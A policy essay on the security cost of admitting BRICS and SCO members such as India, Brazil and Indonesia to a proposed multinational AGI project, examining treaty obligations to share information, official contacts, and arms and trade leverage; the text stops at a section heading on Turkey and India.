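# The security cost of admitting BRICS and Shanghai Cooperation Organisation members to a joint AGI project

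## The proposed project, the candidate states and the groupings they belong to

A joint AGI project is a proposed programme, owned and overseen by several governments, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. No such project exists. Private companies build the most capable systems today, and the idea of a shared public programme appears mostly in research notes and policy papers. These proposals usually centre on the United States and a small circle of its allies. That leaves out most of humanity, including India, Brazil and Indonesia, three large democracies with about a quarter of the world's people between them. Admitting them would make it easier to present the project as done on the world's behalf, but it might also expose the project's secrets. All three countries belong to BRICS, a consultative grouping that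 includes China and Russia. India also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security body, and Brazil and Indonesia have signed up to a new AI organisation that China set up in 2026.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a single secure developer that would build advanced AI while its member states barred everyone else from doing so. In January 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill set out a more concrete design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He modelled it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries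 real influence over a small number of decisions while the US runs things day to day. MacAskill calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base", and Forethought doesn't currently plan to take the work further. But the design includes numbers and draft treaty language, so it can be used to work out what admitting another state would change.

### MacAskill's members and votes

The design starts with nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which qualify because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the semiconductor supply chain and qualify because their ability to withhold supplies gives them hard power. These four get in without any test of how well they keep secrets. MacAskill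 doesn't draw this conclusion, but the division between founders and other countries therefore partly reflects bargaining strength, and it would be a mistake to read it as a security ranking.

Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The US holds 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed to stop training their own frontier models. Latecomers can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may also buy equity, but they don't vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting its basic aims, need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

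If every share carries a vote, the US can block any major decision, since everyone else together has 48%. The nine founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds they need to pass anything over the objections of every state that joined later. Latecomers' votes start to matter when the founders disagree. The US needs a little under 15 points on top of its own 52, and an India that had bought 15% of the equity could supply them alone. Only the requirement that six founders agree would then protect the other eight, and the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves that requirement out, perhaps by mistake. Because the treaty's wording requires only two-thirds of vote share, a large latecomer could help the US outvote the UK and Japan on the release of model weights.

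A candidate state would join as a non-founding member. Any government that buys equity and keeps the rules may join, and under the draft treaty, excluding a willing applicant is a major decision. Admission is therefore the default, and a government that wanted to keep Brazil out on security grounds would have to win a two-thirds vote. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to participate. Since China itself is invited, belonging to BRICS alongside it can hardly disqualify a candidate.

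A country that joins after the founders would get a share of the profits, a vote, the right to buy frontier chips and, if it contributes more than 1% of the investment, a seat on the board of governors. Half of the project's computing would be in the US and the rest in other founding countries, and only founders would hold parts of the encrypted weights. Non-members in good standing would receive cheap, restricted access to the models, a share of the equity and promises to respect their sovereignty. MacAskill divides the 10% of equity set aside for these countries half equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with a little under a fifth of the world's people, would receive slightly less than 1% of the project's total equity without paying. For a candidate state, membership would therefore mainly add a vote and the right to buy frontier chips.

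MacAskill concedes that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any international control over AGI. The nine founders have roughly 9% of the world's population, and adding India, Brazil and Indonesia would bring that to about a third. Population share is a crude measure of legitimacy in the sense of meeting a fair standard. Whether governments and publics would accept the project's authority is a separate matter. They might accept a narrow project that paid them well, or reject a broad one that the US controlled.

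In a table comparing an international project with one run by the US government alone, Forethought lists "More actors, which could make infosecurity harder" as a drawback. Infosecurity, or information security, means protecting data and computer systems from theft, tampering and disruption. The table does not estimate the added risk or distinguish between actors, so New Zealand counts the same as India. Whether a joint project would be less secure also depends on what it would replace. Compared with regulated private companies, the same table lists infosecurity as a likely gain, because governments would be more involved.

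### What the project would have to guard

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Nobody can memorise them, so a thief has to reach a machine that holds them, or recruit someone who can, and then move a very large file without being noticed. MacAskill worries mainly that a state outside the project could then use stolen weights to build more advanced systems unsafely.

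Research secrets are the training methods, code and results that would let a rival build a similar model. The code is a file, much smaller than the weights. Much of the rest is knowledge that one engineer can explain to another in conversation, including which approaches failed, which can save a competitor months. This knowledge leaks in fragments when people change jobs or talk too freely, and the owner may never find out. Encrypting the weights and dividing them among several governments would not protect what researchers remember. A state that steals the weights gets one model, which it can run immediately but which will become outdated. If it steals the methods instead, it needs chips and skilled people to train its own model, but with both it can go on to build later models too.

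The project's computers hold the weights and much of the research, and an intruder could copy a model, alter it or shut it down. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres, so that the US could not build AGI with its partners' money and then seize it. This adds a security risk that he doesn't discuss, since an attacker could try to get hold of a switch through any government with access to one.

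### Four groupings

BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The first four held a summit in 2009 and South Africa joined soon after. The group has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The chair rotates each year, and the leaders issue declarations by consensus on subjects from development finance to reform of the United Nations. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in 2024 and Indonesia in January 2025, bringing the membership to ten. Some counts include Saudi Arabia as an eleventh member. It received an invitation in 2023 and has attended meetings since, and Brazil listed it as a member when it held the chair in 2025, but through that year Saudi Arabia had not announced that it had completed its accession. Ten is the safer count, and the difference does not affect the discussion of the candidate states.

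The SCO is more formally organised than BRICS. China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan founded it in Shanghai in 2001 to cooperate against what they called terrorism, separatism and extremism. It has a charter, a secretariat in Beijing and a counter-terrorism centre in Tashkent. Its members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes if nobody objects. India and Pakistan joined in 2017, Iran in 2023 and Belarus in 2024. SCO membership looks like the greater espionage concern, because the organisation's work involves security services. But India and Pakistan are both members despite having fought several wars with each other, which is some evidence that members need not trust each other much.

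The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest of the four. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. No G7 or EU country had joined when The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* appeared that autumn.

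Neither Xinhua nor the Chinese foreign ministry released a full list of signatories at the time, according to RTP's *China lança organização internacional para governação da IA com 29 países*. The ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) names five besides China, including Indonesia. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti published the complete list in *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). It includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa but not India or the UAE. There are good reasons to believe it. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) gave a breakdown of six named countries, including Brazil, plus ten African and twelve Asian ones. The Russian list matches this exactly, with Nicaragua as the one remaining country. South Africa's government news service also calls the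 country a founding member, in allAfrica's *South Africa, China Deepen AI and Science Partnership At Global Summit* (2026).

Eight more states, including Iran and Viet Nam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That brings the total to 37. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, and La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* both give 38 without naming the additional state. It could be India or the United Arab Emirates, though a signature from either would probably have made headlines. If India has not signed, it is the only one of the SCO's ten members outside WAICO.

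A signature is also a weaker commitment than it sounds. China became the first country to ratify only in November 2026, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported, so until then Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa had signed but not ratified. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* describes Brazil's signature as a hedge between Washington and Beijing, and notes that the government was also advancing an AI bill along European lines. That seems right to the extent that signing commits Brazil to little. The commitment may become more demanding, because the organisation is already operating. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing.

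The press presents Pax Silica as the American counterpart to WAICO; UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, relaying the South China Morning Post, describes WAICO as its competitor. The US launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to keep the supply chains for AI and semiconductors, from minerals to finished chips, out of Chinese control. Its members sign a political declaration rather than a treaty, and no vote or common authority binds them afterwards. Japan, South Korea, the UK and Australia, four of MacAskill's nine founders, were among the first to sign. The UAE followed in January 2026 and India in February.

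The table shows where the five states stood in December 2026.

| State | BRICS | SCO | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Founding member | Member since 2017 | Not among the 37 named signatories | Signed February 2026 |
| Brazil | Founding member | No | Signed July 2026 | No known signature |
| Indonesia | Member since 2025 | No | Signed July 2026 | No known signature |
| South Africa | Member since 2010 | No | Signed July 2026 | No known signature |
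| UAE | Member since 2024 | Partner, not a member | Not among the 37 named signatories | Signed January 2026 |

All five candidates are in BRICS, so BRICS membership doesn't distinguish the risky ones from the safe ones. India and the UAE have joined the American AI pact but not the Chinese AI organisation, and the other three have done the reverse. India has the closest formal security tie to China and Russia of the five, but it is also one of the two with a formal tie to the American chip supply chain. A ranking of the candidates by membership therefore depends on which grouping is considered first.

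### Which tie, by which route, to which secret

A new member's tie to China or Russia matters to the project only if it opens a path from something the member holds to someone who shouldn't have it. There are four plausible paths. A grouping's rules might oblige the member to share what it knows. China or Russia might use the member's dependence on their arms, equipment or money to demand secrets. Their spies might recruit the member's officials or scientists if its counterintelligence is too weak to catch them. Or their hackers might break into the member's networks, which requires no political tie. This division is an inference from MacAskill's design and from how the groupings work, and no published proposal uses it.

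Each path exposes only what the member has. If Indonesia joined on MacAskill's terms, with a board seat and no custody of anything, a hacker inside a ministry in Jakarta could read board papers, test results and perhaps a timetable for the next model. These would be useful to a rival, but there would be no weights there to copy. Indonesian engineers on the project's staff would carry research secrets home. A data centre on Java would put the weights themselves within reach. The exposure differs across these three cases even though the country and its ties to Beijing stay the same.

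Some of these risks exist even if India is not admitted. Indian engineers already work at American AI companies, and Chinese intelligence could approach them whether or not India joined. So the security cost of admitting India is how much its membership would raise the chance that weights, research secrets or control of the computers reach China or Russia.

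## What BRICS, the SCO and WAICO require members to share

A duty to share is the easiest of the four paths to check, because governments would have had to write it down. If such a duty exists, a candidate state that joined the project would have promised the US to keep the project's secrets and promised China and Russia to pass them on. The groupings' texts differ greatly in legal force. A treaty binds the states that join it, a memorandum usually records an intention, and a leaders' declaration is a political statement that no court can enforce. But states also share plenty of information voluntarily, so it matters who would receive it and whether it would include anything from the project.

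### The SCO's information security treaty

The SCO's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* (2009) comes closest to a duty to share. The member states signed it in Yekaterinburg, and the organisation lists it as a treaty in force. "Information security" here covers more than protecting data and computers. The members' list of threats runs from cybercrime to information that harms another state's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment", a phrase broad enough to cover criticism of a government. *India and Pakistan Are the Newest Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats this posture as controversial and leaves open whether the two countries would adopt it.

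The agreement does oblige the parties to cooperate in sixteen areas, including joint monitoring of threats, the security of critical infrastructure and the training of specialists. Each party tells the others which of its agencies are responsible and how to reach them directly. Officials normally meet every six months to assess threats together and coordinate their responses.

Article 6 of the SCO agreement greatly weakens these obligations where secrets are involved. In the English text on the Indian foreign ministry's website, the parties need not provide any information, and the agreement gives them no grounds for sending information whose disclosure may harm national interests. They may not exchange anything that one of them treats as a state secret under its own law unless a separate agreement covers the transfer. Article 8 leaves each party's obligations under other treaties intact.

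If India classified the project's research as a state secret, the 2009 agreement would forbid Indian officials to give it to China or Russia through this channel. The project's treaty could require every member to classify the research, which would make the two treaties consistent. The weakness is the exception for separate agreements. Agencies may conclude these among themselves, and governments don't always publish them, so the US would want to know which ones India had signed. This reading is an inference from the text, and only the Russian and Chinese versions are authentic, but the exemptions are clear enough that the translation matters little.

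India is probably a party to the agreement, though this isn't quite certain. It signed a Memorandum of Obligations in Tashkent in June 2016 to become a full member of the SCO. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2022) reports that India acceded to 34 SCO agreements as a result, including the Charter and the 2001 convention against terrorism, separatism and extremism, and to three more that took effect later. The 34 are likely to include this agreement, since it is one of the organisation's main security treaties and the ministry publishes its text. It is safer to assume that the agreement binds India.

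Under Article 4, the parties also promise not to attack each other's information systems and to help each other protect them. China and Russia have therefore already promised India not to hack it, but the promise is weak because the parties settle disputes only by consultation.

The other is an awkward item in the list of threats: the use of "a dominant position in the information space" to the detriment of other states. An annex describes this as monopolising the production of software and hardware, and limiting other states' part in technological cooperation. A US-led project that sold frontier chips only to its members and paid others not to train their own frontier models would fit that description fairly well. China could put the project on the agenda of a six-monthly meeting, where Indian officials would face questions about it from the agencies most interested in the answers. The officials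 could decline to answer, but they would still need to be prepared for the questions.

### Counter-terrorism data

The Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure (RATS) is the SCO's counter-terrorism centre in Tashkent. Under the *Agreement Between the Member States of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization on the Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure*, member governments send officials to work on its executive committee. RATS keeps a database of people and organisations that members link to terrorism, separatism or extremism. India has a post at RATS and the post of Deputy Secretary-General at the SCO secretariat in Beijing, and pays 5.9% of the SCO's budget, according to *India SCO Cooperation*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

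An SCO convention on counter-terrorism imposes a firmer duty to cooperate than the information security agreement does. Under the convention, the parties' agencies "shall collaborate", either by answering requests for assistance or by volunteering information. They can do this through RATS, diplomatic channels or Interpol. The SCO's counter-terrorism conventions deal with subjects far from machine learning, so a request for training code or test results would fall outside them.

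A request for information about a person might fall within the SCO's 2001 convention, which covers separatism as well as terrorism. China treats many Tibetan and Uyghur activists abroad as separatists. Suppose an Indian institute worked for the project and employed a Tibetan exile. If China inquired about that person, a careless reply could reveal where the person worked and with whom. India has sheltered the Tibetan leadership since 1959 and would have strong reason to refuse. Even a full answer would only identify people and their employer, which would help an intelligence recruiter but do much less harm than a stolen secret.

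### The Bishkek documents

SCO leaders met in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, on 31 August and 1 September 2026. The Azerbaijani news agency Trend lists 28 documents from the summit, most on subjects such as drugs, energy and ports. Four could matter to a joint AGI project: a cooperation plan on information security for 2026–2028, regulations for a Universal Centre against security threats, a memorandum on AI, and a concept for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry.

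The Universal Centre deserves the most attention because it would give members a permanent place to exchange information about cyber threats. It will contain an information security centre and a centre against transnational organised crime, according to Xinhua's text of the Bishkek Declaration. The leaders hoped it would start substantive work soon, so it had not yet started in September. India's foreign ministry welcomed the decision. *SCO summit yields 13 outcome agreements*, The Tribune's report of the ministry's account, describes the centre as strengthening "security information exchange" and joint work against terrorism, extremism and organised crime. The ministry's own brief adds cyber and information threats to that list.

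Bodies of this kind usually share technical traces of attacks, such as samples of malicious code and the addresses of the servers behind them. This helps all members against most crime, but it works badly when the attacker is also a member. If Indian investigators found Chinese hackers in the network of an institute that held project research and reported the traces to the centre, they would reveal to the hackers that India had discovered them and which tools had exposed them. The hackers could then switch to tools India didn't know, and India would lose an advantage even though it had disclosed no project secret. India would therefore have to decide case by case whether to report, and nothing in the public accounts of the centre suggests that reporting is compulsory.

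The 2026–2028 plan is harder to judge because only its title is widely known. The title uses the same term as the 2009 agreement, "international information security". Such a plan would normally carry out that agreement, and Article 6 would then cover it. But the leaders may have agreed on more specific exchanges. A project considering admitting India would ask to read the plan.

The AI memorandum, which Kyrgyzstan proposed, looks milder. At a forum in Urumqi that month, Kyrgyz state secretary Arslan Koichiev suggested joint pilot projects in farming, transport, health care and environmental monitoring (Trend, 2026). India's foreign ministry described the memorandum as a chance to share India's digital and AI experience and expand technology partnerships. A crop-monitoring project would hardly need frontier research, but the memorandum could still pose a security risk if the Indian engineers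 on a joint pilot with China had also worked for the AGI project.

A shared data centre could be more dangerous, because its operators can reach the machines. An Indian ministry that processed project material on SCO computing capacity would expose it to Chinese or Russian operators. But a concept is an early planning document, and no member has to use shared capacity once it exists. On MacAskill's terms India would hold no model weights, so the material at risk would be board papers and research. A simple rule could keep both off SCO machines.

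The ministry's account of the summit names 13 outcomes but omits the information security plan and the data centre concept. These omissions may not signal dissent, since the account also omits the ports roadmap and the statement on the family. The ministry may just have picked what it thought Indian readers would care about. The summit's results may not amount to much in any case. The Kyrgyz writer Kuban Abdymen, broadly a supporter, concedes that members' differing interests make consensus difficult. *Bishkek SCO Summit* (Abdymen, 2026) proposes judging the summit by the projects that follow rather than by the number of documents.

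### BRICS declarations and the central banks' channel

In the New Delhi Declaration, adopted on 12 September 2026, the BRICS leaders promised closer collaboration on information and communication technologies "based on each country's national priorities and international commitments", according to SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026). A treaty obligation to keep a joint project's research secret would be an international commitment, so a candidate state such as Brazil could honour it without breaching the wording of the declaration.

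The practical measures are modest. The leaders backed a repository where members can display their digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. They also encouraged each member to nominate a national branch for the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, which works on 5G, 6G, satellite links and industrial uses of AI (Aulakh, 2026, *Brics nations support open, safe and interoperable ICT ecosystem*). The repository would hold what governments choose to show. Engineers are more likely to meet through the institute, and a candidate would create a risk for itself if it sent its best AI people both there and to the project, though it has no obligation to do so.

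On AI, the leaders mainly committed to carrying out their earlier statement on global AI governance. They also endorsed annual cyber security exercises for the financial sector. In Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’*, Sandeep K. Shukla, a cybersecurity expert and director of IIIT Hyderabad, points out that the cooperation on cybercrime is not binding. He notes that the declaration encourages states to sign the UN convention on cybercrime, but India, which hosted the summit and adopted the text, had not signed the convention.

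The drafting also suggests that governments don't treat every sentence as a promise. *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026) repeats a passage on the Global South as a driver for positive change almost word for word from the Rio de Janeiro declaration by BRICS (2025), with climate change the only addition to its list of challenges. Sentences repeated from one summit to the next are weak evidence of what Brazil or Indonesia would feel obliged to hand over.

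BRICS members do regularly share information through one arrangement, the BRICS Rapid Information Security Channel. Finance and central bank deputies approved it in May 2020, under Russia's chairmanship, according to an e-booklet on financial cyber security that BRICS members compiled through the channel. Central banks and financial market regulators use it to exchange data on computer attacks, according to the Bank of Russia's *BRICS central banks discuss cyber security issues*. They use a shared template to report attacks. They have also held four days of joint drills at Innopolis University in Russia. The Bank of Russia says national teams investigated a simulated incident and reconstructed each step the attackers had taken. In one scenario, criminals broke into a financial institution through a flaw in its supplier's systems.

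A software flaw reported by a central bank could also expose an AI laboratory. Suppose the Brazilian central bank and a Brazilian laboratory working for the project used the same software. If the bank reported an unrepaired flaw in it through the BRICS channel, Russian or Chinese agencies could learn of the flaw and use it against the laboratory. There is no known published case of this happening through the channel. Delaying reports until the supplier had repaired the flaw would remove most of the danger, and the channel's published aims don't rule out such a delay.

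### WAICO's agreement

WAICO is a separate case because its founding document is a treaty, which Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have signed. The public summaries describe WAICO's purposes and functions but not what members must do. The RCC's summary lists wider access to AI technologies and services as one of its objectives. That isn't a duty to provide models or research, though only the treaty's text could settle whether members have one.

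Xinhua also reports that members will follow a principle of "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". This is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, which Beijing has used for years about the Belt and Road, its infrastructure lending programme, so "joint contribution" probably doesn't oblige members to share what they know. BRICS leaders used nearly the same words in New Delhi, and India agreed to them even though it rejects the Belt and Road.

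Under general treaty law, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it ratifies or makes clear that it won't. Keeping another organisation's research secret would hardly defeat WAICO's purpose. Once Brazil ratifies, pressure to share would more likely come from work on standards. If WAICO members drew up common tests for dangerous AI, Brazilian experts who knew the project's tests would have to avoid describing them, and might find it hard to tell which of their ideas came from the project. The project could settle this in advance by deciding which test methods to publish.

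### Whether membership itself creates a duty to disclose

Membership would generally oblige a state to disclose the project's information only if a text covered that information and left the member no right to refuse. The table compares the instruments on these two points.

| Instrument | Legal force | Recipients | What could come from the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCO information security agreement, 2009 | Treaty; no duty to supply information | Other parties' security agencies | Reports of attacks, if a member offers them |
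| SCO counter-terrorism conventions and RATS | Treaties; duty to collaborate on terrorism, separatism and extremism | Police and security agencies | Details about individual staff |
| SCO Universal Centre | Leaders approved its regulations in 2026 | The centre's staff and members' agencies | Traces of an intrusion |
| SCO information security plan, 2026–2028 | Plan; details unclear | Probably the same agencies | Unclear |
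| SCO AI memorandum | Framework for cooperation | Governments and their project partners | General AI know-how |
| SCO data centre concept | Planning document | Operators of any shared centre | Whatever a member stores there |
| BRICS New Delhi Declaration | Political statement | No fixed recipient | Nothing specific |
| BRICS information security channel | Working arrangement | Central banks and financial regulators | Flaws in shared suppliers' products |
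| WAICO agreement | Treaty; few ratifications | Members and the organisation's staff | Test methods, if members discuss them |

The claim has some basis in India's case, since joining the SCO brought it dozens of legal commitments that Brazil and Indonesia don't have. Unpublished protocols may add to them. But as far as is known, these commitments leave control of secrets with the state that holds them. The SCO Charter of 2002 also lets a member stay out of any project that doesn't interest it, and the others may go ahead without it. The Bishkek summit amended the Charter, but India's foreign ministry described the change as a way to shape the organisation's institutions and bring English into its work. A government wouldn't normally describe a new duty to disclose that way.

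The clearest example of an agreement that requires sharing is the Five Eyes partnership, which binds five of the project's proposed founders. It grew out of a 1946 agreement in which Britain and the United States made the exchange of signals intelligence unrestricted unless both agreed to an exception. The SCO has the opposite default, so its members have no duty to share information unless the member holding it agrees.

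India has also repeatedly refused to go along with the SCO's majority. In June 2025 its defence minister, Rajnath Singh, declined to sign a joint statement at a meeting of SCO defence ministers in Qingdao, and the meeting ended without one. The draft mentioned violence in Pakistan's Balochistan province but not the attack that had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir that April. Also in June, India stayed out of the discussions on an SCO statement condemning Israel's strikes on Iran.

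India's opposition to the Belt and Road has lasted longer. One of the programme's main routes crosses territory in Kashmir that Pakistan holds and India claims. The Bishkek Declaration lists eight of the SCO's ten members as supporters of the programme, leaving out only India and China, which runs it. At the same summit, Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said that all connectivity efforts should respect sovereignty and territorial integrity, according to The Tribune.

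These refusals show that the SCO cannot force India to act against what it sees as its interests, even under public pressure at a meeting in China. But India does sometimes give way on the wording of statements. In Bishkek, Modi's government accepted a declaration that reaffirmed the SCO's condemnation of strikes on Iran. Public refusals are also weak evidence about confidential deals, because a government could refuse to sign a communiqué and still trade intelligence with Russia. Whether it did so would depend on what it wanted from Russia, including arms and equipment ties, which are a separate path to leverage.

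BRICS members are no more united. In May 2026 their foreign ministers met in New Delhi and failed to agree on a joint declaration, according to Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026). They were split over the war involving Iran, so India, as chair, issued its own statement. The ministers still reaffirmed their commitment to solidarity and consensus in the text reproduced by lcbackerblog (2026). By September the leaders had agreed on wording, despite continuing differences between Iran and the UAE.

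The quarrel makes it hard to picture the UAE passing project secrets to Tehran out of loyalty to BRICS. It has less bearing on the UAE's dealings with Beijing, which don't depend on Iran. Brazil and Indonesia have no comparable record of refusals, but they aren't in the SCO, so they have had far fewer security commitments to refuse.

### Openings without obligation

Even if no text obliges a candidate to share information, a sceptic can still argue that the groupings create a security risk by bringing its officials into regular contact with Chinese and Russian ones. No published author makes this argument about a joint AGI project; it is an inference from how often officials meet. A shared working group makes it easier for an intelligence officer to recruit a source, because the officer can learn who has valuable information, meet that person repeatedly and discover what they want or fear.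 Delegates exchange telephone numbers, travel with their phones and laptops, and get to know each other over years of dinners.

SCO and BRICS members meet often. SCO defence ministers, prosecutors general and secretaries of national security councils meet regularly, according to India's Press Information Bureau (2020). SCO leaders in Bishkek wanted more joint counter-terrorism exercises. BRICS members reported more than four hundred meetings and events in thirty Indian cities during India's 2026 chairmanship, on subjects from parliaments to business. André Molina, the Brazilian presidency's information security secretary, said on the website Brazil ran as BRICS chair that in 2025 officials discussed rapid response mechanisms for cyber incidents and direct points of contact between members.

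The people who attend these meetings and the people likely to know about the project would overlap most among senior officials. Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, opened a two-day meeting of senior BRICS security officials in New Delhi in June 2026 (Africanews, *BRICS security meeting concludes in New Delhi amid global uncertainty*, 2026). In 2023, he and his American counterpart launched a US–India initiative on critical technologies, including AI. The national security adviser would probably be one of the first Indians to hear about the project, and would keep meeting Chinese and Russian officials afterwards. Doval, a former head of India's domestic intelligence service, is unlikely to let something slip, but the junior officials who write his briefing papers and carry them to meetings have less experience and get less attention from his security staff.

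Contact by itself adds less risk than one might expect from the number of meetings. Most participants are police officers, central bankers, diplomats and customs officials who would know nothing about AI training, and most of those from defence ministries would know little more. German, Japanese and British officials also meet Chinese counterparts at the UN, at the G20 and in bilateral talks, though seldom in a standing forum of security services. More importantly, Indian officials already attend SCO meetings and would continue to whether or not India joined the project, but admission would change how much some of them know.

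The argument therefore depends on whether the same people would attend the groupings' meetings and hold the project's secrets. India can easily keep the two roles separate in counter-terrorism, since the official it sends to RATS in Tashkent need never hear about the project. This is harder in cyber security, because few people have the skills, and the specialists best able to protect an Indian laboratory's networks are also the ones the government would naturally send to the SCO's six-monthly consultations or the Universal Centre.

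## Arms, equipment and money as sources of Chinese and Russian leverage

China or Russia could also privately ask a member government for the project's secrets and tie the request to something the government needs, such as missiles, network repairs or export sales. The request would need neither a treaty nor a written record. No published author traces this route for a joint AGI project, so the steps below are an inference from how arms and trade ties work.

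### How a tie turns into pressure

Suppose India has joined the project and is fighting Pakistan. Its long-range air defences fire Russian missiles, and after a week it needs more. Russia says a delay at the factory is holding up the delivery. A Russian official then hints to an Indian counterpart that the missiles would arrive sooner if Russia could see the project's latest test results.

Russia could obtain the project's results by threatening to withhold missiles from India only if four conditions hold. India must have no other source of missiles that fit its launchers. Someone in Delhi must be able to obtain the results without the project noticing. The government must fear empty launchers more than expulsion from the project. And Russia must be willing to lose a customer if Delhi refuses. Losing India would be expensive, because it received 48% of Russia's arms exports in 2021–25, according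 to George, Djokic and colleagues' *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Governments use economic pressure more often to change another state's public conduct than to obtain secrets. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine and blocked much of its coal. Australia didn't withdraw the call, and China had dropped the measures by 2024. A demand for secrets would be harder to enforce this way, because the project's other members would notice a sudden trade ban and ask what lay behind it, even if China invented a reason.

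Foreign technicians can do harm even if no one makes a threat. The engineers who install and service foreign equipment learn who works at a site and how its owner protects it, and an intelligence service can place its own officers among them. Their employer can also call them home. In mid-2025 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, reportedly withdrew hundreds of Chinese engineers from its Indian factories while Beijing was discouraging companies from moving skills and machinery to India. The withdrawal was a nuisance, but the factories kept running, so it gave China little to bargain with.

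The maker of a network's equipment may have access to the network that the member government never agreed to. The company that supplies a mobile network writes its software, sends the updates and often does maintenance remotely. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, though Huawei, the country's largest maker of telecom equipment, says it would refuse to spy on customers. Good encryption hides what people send but not whom they contact, so Huawei equipment in Brazil might reveal which Brazilian engineers were in touch with the project. A cloud provider is a bigger worry because its own machines process the customer's data.

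### How much each candidate depends on China and Russia

India is the only one of the three main candidates that relies heavily on Russian arms. Russia supplied 40% of India's major arms imports in 2021–25, down from 51% in 2016–20 and 70% in 2011–15, according to George and colleagues. The table shows each country's arms figures alongside its trade with China. The trade shares are rounded from national statistics for 2024 (for India, the year to March 2025).

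| State | Three largest arms suppliers, 2021–25 | Goods exports sold to China | Goods imports bought from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Russia 40%, France 29%, Israel 15% | About 3% | About 16% |
| Brazil | France 62%, Sweden 18%, Italy 8.6% | About 28% | About 24% |
| Indonesia | Italy 40%, US 16%, France 14% | About 24% | About 31% |

SIPRI's 40% figure probably understates India's dependence on Russia, because it counts new deliveries and India still operates old Russian tanks and fighters that need Russian parts. In 2021 the US Congressional Research Service reported that many analysts thought India's forces could not operate effectively without Russian-supplied equipment, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. But India's planned orders include up to 140 French combat aircraft and six German submarines, so Russia's share of new deliveries may keep falling.

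For Brazil and Indonesia, any Russian or Chinese leverage would have to come from trade and networks. Neither Russia nor China is among the three largest arms suppliers of either country, or of the UAE, which buys mainly from the US, France and South Korea. China buys more than a quarter of Brazil's exports, chiefly soya beans, iron ore and oil, and Brazil would struggle to replace a customer of that size. But China also needs the soya beans, especially during a trade dispute with the US, the other big supplier.

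Chinese network equipment is common in Brazil and Indonesia, though market share data are poor. Estimates from around 2021 put Huawei's share of the equipment in Brazil's mobile networks at between a third and a half. When Brazil auctioned its 5G frequencies that year, it let operators keep buying from Huawei but made them pay for a separate federal government network whose supplier rules in effect excluded the company. Indonesia has no dependable market share figure, but Huawei and ZTE supply its largest mobile operators, and Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent run cloud data centres there. After a deadly border clash with China in 2020, India in practice shut Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks, though older Chinese equipment remains in use.

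Several of the founding members MacAskill proposes are just as exposed to China. Australia sells about a third of its goods exports there, a larger share than Brazil does. A widely quoted 2022 estimate put Chinese companies' share of Germany's 5G radio equipment at 59%, and Germany later gave its operators until the end of 2026 to remove Chinese parts from their core networks. A rule excluding countries that have Chinese equipment in their 5G networks or send a large share of their exports to China would keep out some founders and let India in. The project would do better to check for Chinese equipment in the buildings and networks where members do its work.

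### Turkey, India and the same missile system

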